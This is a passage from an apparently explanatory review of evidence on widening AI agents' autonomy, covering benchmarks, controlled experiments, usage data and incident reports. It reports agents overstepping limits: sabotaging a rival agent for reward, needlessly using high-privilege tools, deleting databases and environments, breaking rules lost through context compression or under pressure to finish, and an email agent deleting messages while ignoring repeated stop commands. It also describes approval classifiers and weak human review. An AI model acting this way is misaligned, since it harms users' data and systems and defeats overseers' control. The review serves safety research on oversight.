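Yang and colleagues tested whether safety training gives agents a general habit of caution that users could rely on when they add tools. They used AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. AgentAlign cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of high-privilege tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's harm score also fell sharply, but its unnecessary use of high-privilege tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

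Yang and colleagues then trained three models on this specific problem. The models first learned from examples in which an agent compares the tools' permissions and recognises a temporary error as temporary. They then practised on new tasks, with the highest reward for finishing with low-privilege tools and the heaviest penalty for using a high-privilege tool without trying the others. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.02%. Two smaller models ended at 39.71% and 18.93%, and the one with the lower rate reasons at length before acting. All three kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general ability. The test scenarios were new but built on the same principles as the training scenarios, so it is unclear how far the improvement would extend to other kinds of tool.

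*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence that safe habits can last once learned. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but leave something out. For example, one asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it before any extra training, but asked for the amount after safety training.

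Plaut trained four small open-weight models for safety and then for helpfulness, expecting the second round to undo the first. The measure was

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training (a score of 0.84, where 0 means none remained and 1 means all of it did). When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

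This counts against the idea that safe behavior disappears whenever something changes. But Plaut varied the training and left the tools alone, whereas giving an agent more autonomy changes its tools without retraining it. The study also used only one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak.

The two results are compatible. Plaut trained and tested the models on the same kind of task. AgentAlign taught models to refuse harmful requests, but every request in ToolPrivBench is harmless, and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. Caution may hold up well in the kind of situation where a model learned it but not carry over to a new kind.

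### Permissions that agents hold but do not use

An agent may also have a permission and not use it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put two agents in charge of separate software releases that competed for the same machines. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release, but its account could also cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi kept the permissions and tasks fixed and varied the reward, whether a menu of possible actions listed those that would affect the other release, and whether the menu stated their consequences.

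Under the competitive reward, an agent received 50 + (own score − other's score)/2. An agent about to score 0 while the other scored 100 would get 50 − 50 = 0. If it sabotaged the other release so that both scored 0, it would get 50. Under the independent reward, only its own score counted, so sabotage gained it nothing.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with the other's release.

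| Reward | Interference on the menu | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The first row combines four conditions for each model. No agent interfered in any of them, although the necessary tool was always available. In some of these runs GLM-5 often returned no text, so its zeros are less reliable. In an earlier, smaller test with a queue of security incidents, it interfered once in ten runs without a listed action. Permission alone therefore had almost no effect in this setting.

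That is reassuring about permissions an agent holds by accident. It also means a user could grant a permission, see no misuse for months and mistake this for restraint, when the agent had never considered using it. A redesigned menu could then change the agent's behavior even if its permissions stayed the same. A trial of a new permission is therefore informative only if the agent had realistic occasions to use it and knew that it could.

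Kanchi's experiment also comes close to testing the gain threshold discussed under game theory. When the action was listed and its consequence stated, raising the possible gain from 0 to up to 50 increased interference from 3 runs to 52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6 to 48 for DeepSeek. In most cases of interference, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent in its written reasoning. However, the experiment compared only two levels of gain, so it cannot show whether interference jumps at a threshold or rises steeply as the gain increases. The agents also had no reputation to protect, and the one that started behind never finished its own release, so it is unclear whether it had a workable alternative to interfering.

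Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their 100 combined runs. They usually explained that interfering would harm the other agent or be unfair to it, and less often cited the limits of their assignment. An agent motivated mainly by avoiding harm or unfairness might still exceed its authority when it saw no victim. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested.

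### Looser supervision and different software

Several other experiments keep the model the same and change the software or rules around it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents did more than a user had asked, such as deleting the only backup of some passwords while tidying a folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. The rate was 5.4% in Codex CLI and 10.4% in Gemini CLI. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to permission rules, but the products also differ in their instructions and tools.

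*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), another comparison of similar size, found much smaller differences between software. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the averages for different software ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%. OpenHands was also in this comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its rate was 14.0%, compared with 13.5% and 18.9% for two alternatives. The danger of permissive software evidently varies with the model and task.

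Explicit limits help only partly. When Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph stating what the user had authorised, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% on a set of matched scenarios. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of how agents use packaged skills, gave models documents that stated in plain language what each skill could and could not do, but failure rates still ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

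*The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026) compares models that act directly with the same models when they plan or reflect first, and calls these autonomy levels. Conduct changed from level to level without consistently getting better or worse, and some models barely changed. The lack of a consistent trend does not count against the argument about promotion, because reflecting before acting gives an agent no wider permissions or additional power.

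Removing a human check corresponds more directly to granting autonomy. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took scenarios that agents had handled safely and changed one feature at a time. Removing oversight made 45 of 86 safe cases unsafe (52.3%), while increasing the scale of the possible harm did so in 14 of 78 (17.9%). In one case, models at first did not send customers' personal data to outsiders, but they did when the user approved the sharing in advance and then became unavailable.

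A user who stops reviewing an assistant's emails makes a similar change, so this is some of the best evidence that promotion can affect an agent's choices as well as remove someone who corrects them. The 52.3% probably overestimates that effect, because starting only from safe cases means that random variation can make the results look worse but never better. Both variations share this bias, so the difference between 52.3% and 17.9% is more informative than either figure. One could also argue that a user who approves something in advance has authorised it, even if the agent should still have asked.

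### The missing long record

None of these experiments measures how well an agent's long record before promotion predicts its conduct afterward. ToolPrivBench comes close in some respects, but its high-privilege tools are present from the start, so it has no period before promotion, and each run ends after five turns, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

The experiments estimate π(a | s), the chance that an agent takes a given action in a given situation, and simulate the harm h. Researchers choose the situations, often because they are difficult, so the results provide little information about p(s), how often such situations would come up in use. An agent with an 85% violation rate on ambiguous transfers could therefore have a very low rate over a year of ordinary banking if ambiguous requests are rare.

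Researchers could fill much of this gap with little effort for agents that remember nothing between tasks. Such an agent handles its 601st task the same way whether or not it has done the first 600, so researchers could test many models under narrow and wide permissions in any order and see whether good results in one condition predict good results in the other. The figures for Llama and Mistral, and for the three models tested with and without tool errors, suggest that the models' ranking can reverse between conditions. But five results from mostly small models are not enough to tell how often that happens.

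An agent with a memory is harder to study because its record of past actions may influence what it does next. Notes on hundreds of approved actions could make it more careful about its user's preferences, or quicker to assume that the next action is fine too. Researchers could test this by giving the same deletion tool to two copies of an email assistant, one with six months of approved work in its memory and one with none, and comparing which messages they delete.

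## Controlled experiments: the same model on longer tasks

Even an agent that starts each task with an empty memory builds one up as it works, because its earlier actions become part of the text it reads before choosing the next one. Suppose a user who checked the email assistant after every ten steps (a step is one action, such as opening or filing a message) now checks only after every 1,000. The assistant will come to rely on conclusions from hundreds of steps earlier that nobody has corrected. A longer task therefore gives the assistant more autonomy even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

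### Errors at a constant rate

The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. At 99.9% per step, an agent completes about 95% of 50-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. An agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length t = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

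If this model were right, a record of short tasks would be good evidence about long ones. Suppose the assistant has completed 600 ten-step tasks, or 6,000 steps, without an error. The 95% upper bound on its error rate per step is then 0.05%, so it should complete at least 95% of 100-step tasks and 61% of 1,000-step tasks. The second figure is not very reassuring, but more error-free short tasks would raise it.

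Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and can work about ten times as long as the formula suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent errors as a useful null model rather than an established law. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered, a pattern that an average error rate describes poorly. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's *context* (the text it can take into account at once) was.

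### How long are the tasks that agents can do?

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes, mostly on software tasks, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The growth in time horizons comes from better models, not from promotion, but it suggests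 how much work users could now be tempted to hand over at once.

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. If errors came at a constant rate per hour of human time, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. But METR's results do not fit a constant error rate well. GPT-5, METR's example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended more on the task than on luck at each step. An agent that has done one kind of three-hour job well many times will probably keep doing so, but its record is weaker evidence of how it will do on a different three-hour job.

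METR also stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work without supervision. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This distinction is useful when deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy. If the email assistant files 1,000 unrelated messages and starts afresh with each, it does a lot of work between checks, but its record on single messages is still directly relevant. That record is less relevant if the assistant has to remember its decision about the first message when it reaches the thousandth.

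Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A user who doubled the task length at each promotion might see several go smoothly before difficulty began to rise. The task lengths are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

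### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's error rate stays constant, using a task that required little planning or knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

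All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect start. Wrong totals carried forward do not explain the decline, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

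Accuracy might have fallen because the text had grown longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced each model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

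Reasoning models largely avoided the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the software may have removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so that they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

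Many current agents reason before they act, so the dramatic declines in this experiment probably mostly no longer occur. Its scores are probably out of date too, such as the 2,176 additions that GPT-5 could carry out in a single turn in 2025, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But mistakes in a running total are unusually easy to recover from, because a reasoning model can ignore a wrong answer in its context and add the next number correctly. An email assistant that ignores what it wrote yesterday still has to deal with the customer who read it.

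The experiment also shows another way human review can make an assistant look more reliable than it would be without review. A user who corrects every draft also removes errors from the text that the assistant reads before writing the next one, so the assistant builds its record with a history close to the error-free one in the experiment. Once the user stops correcting drafts, the assistant's mistakes stay in the thread. If the assistant is prone to self-conditioning, its error rate will then rise even if each new message is no harder than before.

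### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to manage a simulated investment fund. The agents were told to maximise profit, but during the simulation they received messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. Drift was roughly the share of the money an agent had invested in stocks that served the wrong goal.

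Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while the newer models showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when working alone, generally drifted further. Models that reasoned first resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. For some of these models, keeping to the goal for 30 steps alone was therefore poor evidence of how they would behave when continuing from a history of drift.

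Fewer models recovered when they inherited a longer history of drift. In another version of the experiment, the agent was told to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the emissions phase and the next ten steps before another model took over. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the other models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the ones bought earlier, which looks more like an incomplete switch than a change of goal. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

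An agent whose model hasn't changed seldom takes over a weaker agent's work, although this could happen when several agents share a project. Another test is closer to how an agent is ordinarily given more autonomy, because the same model worked throughout. After the model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed its instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually succeeded. This problem cannot arise on short tasks, because the agent starts each one with the latest instructions. But if a user changes an instruction halfway through a month-long task, the agent may carry on as before.

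### Rules that agents overlook or lose

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the assistant follows that rule. After a lot of unrelated work, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but does not repeat the rule. The assistant then deletes messages without asking, as an agent did in a real inbox in 2026. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios of this kind, none of which involved an attacker. They ran each scenario with a short and a long history, and with and without a reminder of the rule. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent completed the task but broke the rule.

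| Model | Short history, reminder | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

Neither a long history alone nor a missing reminder alone made GPT-5.5 less safe, but the two together did. A record of short tasks would not include that combination. In 11.5% of matched pairs of long runs, GPT-5.5 was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it.

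Shen and colleagues also show how such a risk accumulates. If the chance of a violation on each occasion is at least ε, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of at least one violation in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 occasions. The bound holds even if the occasions are not independent, but only if the risk never falls below ε. If the risk were 1/4 on the first occasion and halved each time, the chance of at least one violation would never exceed 1/2. The 12.4% figure for GPT-5.5 can't be used as ε because it is an average over scenarios, and the failures may come mostly from a few of them.

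Sometimes the agent can no longer read the rule at all. When the history of a task grows too long, the software around the model replaces the older part with a short summary, which is called *context compression* or compaction. The summary is meant to keep the task going, so it may include the remaining work but leave out a rule given at the beginning.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this leads to violations in 1,323 runs across seven models and nine tasks. Each session opened with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it could see the full history. After the history was compressed once, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule was given, they carried out the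 request in 47% of runs.

That last figure suggests that the models broke the rule because compression had removed it, rather than because it had made them reckless. Emailing a lawyer outside the company is normally reasonable, and the agent no longer knew it was forbidden. A closer look at 81 of the compressed runs supports this explanation. The models broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it, and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

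Further tests with GLM-5.1 ruled out length as the cause. The model never broke the rule when it had a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when its history was replaced by a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 had done well in the main test because it wrote good summaries. On a smaller set of tasks, it broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An agent's good conduct on long tasks can thus depend on the software that summarizes its history, which never ran during its short tasks and which its user may never have thought about.

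The kind of rule matters too. Compression raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn to follow many of the general norms in training, but a user's own rules, such as "Ask me before deleting anything", appear only in the context.

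Chen made the compression severe, so the 30% rate may be too high for systems that compress less. The violation rate was 7% when summaries could run to 300 words and 28% when they were limited to 15. But long tasks involve repeated compression, and the rate reached 78% after four rounds. A constant 30% chance per round would give 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, so the risk per round may be roughly constant. The match could be a coincidence, though, because losing a rule does not always lead to a violation.

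This problem has a simple remedy. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many agent frameworks do not compress. Reinserting the rule after every compression also brought violations to zero and added only about 47 tokens (fragments of words).

### Agents that will not leave a task unfinished

People often instruct agents on long tasks to keep going until they finish, but some tasks cannot be finished within the rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three such tasks in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. One was to bring a store of records below its size limit, when the only way to free enough space was to delete records under a legal hold. The others were to release software that lacked the required approval and to send customer data protected by a privacy policy to a partner. The agent could always stop and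 report the problem instead.

In half of the runs without a user, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the software prompted it to continue up to six times if it tried to stop. This raised the violation rate across four models from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate for the one commercial model rose from 0% to 27.1%.

Lee and colleagues then added simulated users, who sent a message whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table covers the three open-weight models, with 144 runs for each condition or kind of user.

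| Condition | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No user, no added pressure to persist | 38.9% |
| No user, pressure to persist | 68.8% |
| Pressure, delegating user (tells the agent to handle it and expresses trust) | 65.3% |
| Pressure, silent or assenting user | 47–49% |
| Pressure, questioning user (asks whether the agent is confident, and why) | 41.7% |

They conclude that violations stay high when oversight is passive and that only a questioning user reduces them. The figures support this best for the delegating user, who made hardly any difference. With silent or assenting users, violations fell most of the way from 68.8% to the questioning user's rate, and the remaining gap of six or seven points could be chance. One possible reason is that in all the runs with users, the agent's first change to a file or database was also held for approval, which didn't happen in the runs without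 users. The pause itself may therefore reduce violations, even if nobody asks a good question.

Written notes partly substituted for a user. In a test on three models, Lee and colleagues told the agent to record what it was doing, why, and on what basis. In runs with no user present, this instruction lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4%. But one model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes in every run and broke the rules exactly as often as it did without them.

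The study varied the pressure to persist, not the length of the task, so it does not show that longer tasks cause violations. It is still relevant because longer tasks tend to come with more pressure to persist. An agent that reaches a dead end can stop and get help if the user checks every ten steps, but if the user has gone away for a week and left instructions to finish, it has to choose between breaking a rule and disappointing the user. The 58.3% rate applies only to tasks that are impossible to complete within the rules.

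### Would a gradual increase in length catch these failures?

On the evidence of these experiments, a user who lengthens tasks in stages would catch some of these failures in time and miss others.

| Failure | Could short tasks have predicted it? | Would gradual lengthening catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Yes, from the error rate per step | Yes |
| Mistakes that lead to more mistakes | Only if nobody corrected the agent during them | Yes, if the user compares early steps with late ones |
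| Overlooking a rule after a long history | No | Probably, if the agent returns to old tasks without a reminder |
| Losing a rule in compression | No | Not before the first compression |
| Taking over another agent's drift | No | Only if agents hand over work during the trial |
| Breaking a rule to finish an impossible task | Only if they included dead ends and no help | Only if the trial includes them too |
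| Rare breakdowns | No | Only with many long runs |

A gradual approach suits self-conditioning because the error rate rises over many steps, giving the user time to notice. Some problems on a much larger scale may also be visible early. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated societies of agents for 15 days, each based on a different model or mixture of models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population, and the differences were visible within the first week. However, there was only one society of each type, so some of the differences may have been due to chance.

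Compression is the clearest case of a threshold. Suppose the software first compresses the assistant's history at step 300, and the user doubles the task length at each stage, from 10 steps to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The first five stages include no compression, so they provide no evidence about its effects. The sixth includes one compression, but only 20 steps follow it. Unless the assistant has a reason to break the rule in those 20 steps, this stage will show no violations either, and the user will move on to 640 steps.

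A user who knows that the threshold exists can test for it without running a long task. Most of the experiments above created the conditions of a long task artificially, by inserting past mistakes, handing the model a bad history or compressing a short one. A user could do the same on a copy of the mailbox, by forcing a compression after 20 steps and then asking for something the rule forbids. This would take minutes and would be more informative than hundreds of ordinary short tasks. It works only for thresholds that somebody has thought of, which is a reason to run some genuinely long tasks as well.

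Each long task is expensive to run, but testing on long tasks doesn't necessarily take more steps in total. The 600 clean ten-step tasks in the earlier example implied a failure rate of at most 39% on 1,000-step tasks, assuming a constant error rate. Six clean 1,000-step tasks contain the same number of steps and give the same bound without that assumption. To lower the bound to 5%, the user would need 59 long tasks in a row without a failure.

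## Deployed systems: usage data and case reports

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the tasks, tools and rules, whereas people who use agents for their own work choose these themselves. The most detailed data on how they do so come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

### How users loosen their supervision

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action, such as running a command, unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a steady accumulation of trust.

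Trust may not explain all of it, because the heaviest users may have been more willing than most to let the agent run on its own from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced one kind of supervision with another. The interruption rate doesn't measure how often the agent made errors, because users interrupted for other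 reasons too. In 32% of cases the user wanted to correct the agent or supply missing information, but in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The longest turns also got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

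### Could agents already handle more?

Anthropic concludes that there is a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures measure different things.

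If the overhang is real, moderate promotions should usually go well, and the objection to promoting agents on their records matters less in practice. But the evidence is only suggestive. Models improved during those months, so the staff figures may reflect that improvement rather than unused capacity in the old models. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. Assuming a constant error rate, it would fall to about 22 minutes for a 95% success rate, so the size of the overhang depends on how many failures the user can accept.

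### Reviewers who approve almost everything

By the summer of 2026, many users had largely stopped checking individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without a request. Some of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python command, for instance, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

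In August, Anthropic began to replace manual approval with *auto mode*, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. To compare the two, it hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

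This weakens one part of the case against relying on a record. In the earlier email example, the user caught 55 of 60 bad drafts, so letting the assistant send its own mail multiplied the errors by twelve. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands lets 86.4% through, so removing that reviewer raises the number carried out by only about 16%. A record built under such weak review is therefore very close to the one the agent would have without review. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less reason to be careful. Real users do examine some things closely, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

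Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, and the comparison could differ across all sessions. As a hypothetical example, if the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto-mode sessions.

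### Permissions and tasks change together

None of these figures shows how often Claude Code failed before and after a user widened its permissions. Even if Anthropic published those rates, they would be hard to interpret because users were also changing what they asked it to do.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic's estimate of the average task's value, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Mistakes in operating software often do more damage than a failed bug fix, so harm could increase after an agent is given more autonomy simply because the work had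 changed. Harm could also decrease if people used automatic approval only for projects they did not mind losing.

The user's knowledge also affects the results. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. Someone who learns on the job may therefore get better results after giving an agent more autonomy, even if the agent has not changed. Anthropic also could not observe what happened to the code after a session ended, when some mistakes would become apparent.

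Agents also seem to get less supervision on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions agents took through its developer interface on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on complex ones. Comparing supervised with unsupervised work would therefore partly mean comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

Anthropic could make a better comparison by measuring harm in the weeks before and after users first switched on automatic approval, for the same model and kind of task. The August change offered another opportunity, because new sessions on some plans moved to auto mode on a fixed date while enterprise customers kept the old default for a while. The date did not depend on how well any one user's agent had been doing, but this comparison would measure the effect of replacing one reviewer with another rather than removing review.

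### Authority that outgrows its purpose

Usage data show how often people widen an agent's permissions, while incident reports describe some of the ways this goes wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. In each, the interaction between a deployed agent and people broke down, and they sorted these breakdowns into 12 kinds of failure. The agent took the lead in 242 incidents, which they call high autonomy, and a person was involved at each step in the other 453. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy.

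One kind is *overextension of delegated authority*, in which permissions that a user granted for one purpose gradually extend to other activities. It appears in 44 incidents, 28 of them at high autonomy. In one, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon cloud service went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

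As Wang and colleagues describe it, Kiro's permissions grew as a side effect of being given a task, not because of its record, so nobody had to ask what that record covered. An overseer cannot postpone or reverse an increase in permissions that nobody has noticed. The access reflected trust in the engineer, who was part of an approval process that did not include the agent.

A permission can also cover more than its purpose suggests. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS. It used a digital key issued for managing internet domains, but the key also let it destroy live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and all the backups stored with it. A user who relies on interrupting an agent would have had no time to do so.

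Sometimes the user extends the agent's autonomy without changing any setting. One driver had used Tesla's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, despite repeated warnings, his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The car then drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. He was still supposed to be supervising, but had apparently come to check less and less often because the system had performed well for months.

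Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so differences between the two levels may partly reflect newer products. The researchers also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which implies that the search missed about 230 incidents overall. All 23 fitted one of the 12 kinds.

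### The inbox deletion

One incident in the collection fits the argument about promotion unusually closely. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to help tidy her email. She was using OpenClaw, which runs an agent on the user's own computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had used the agent successfully on a test inbox for weeks before moving it to her real one. According to the programmer Willison's weblog (2026), she asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

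The agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 telling it to stop while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

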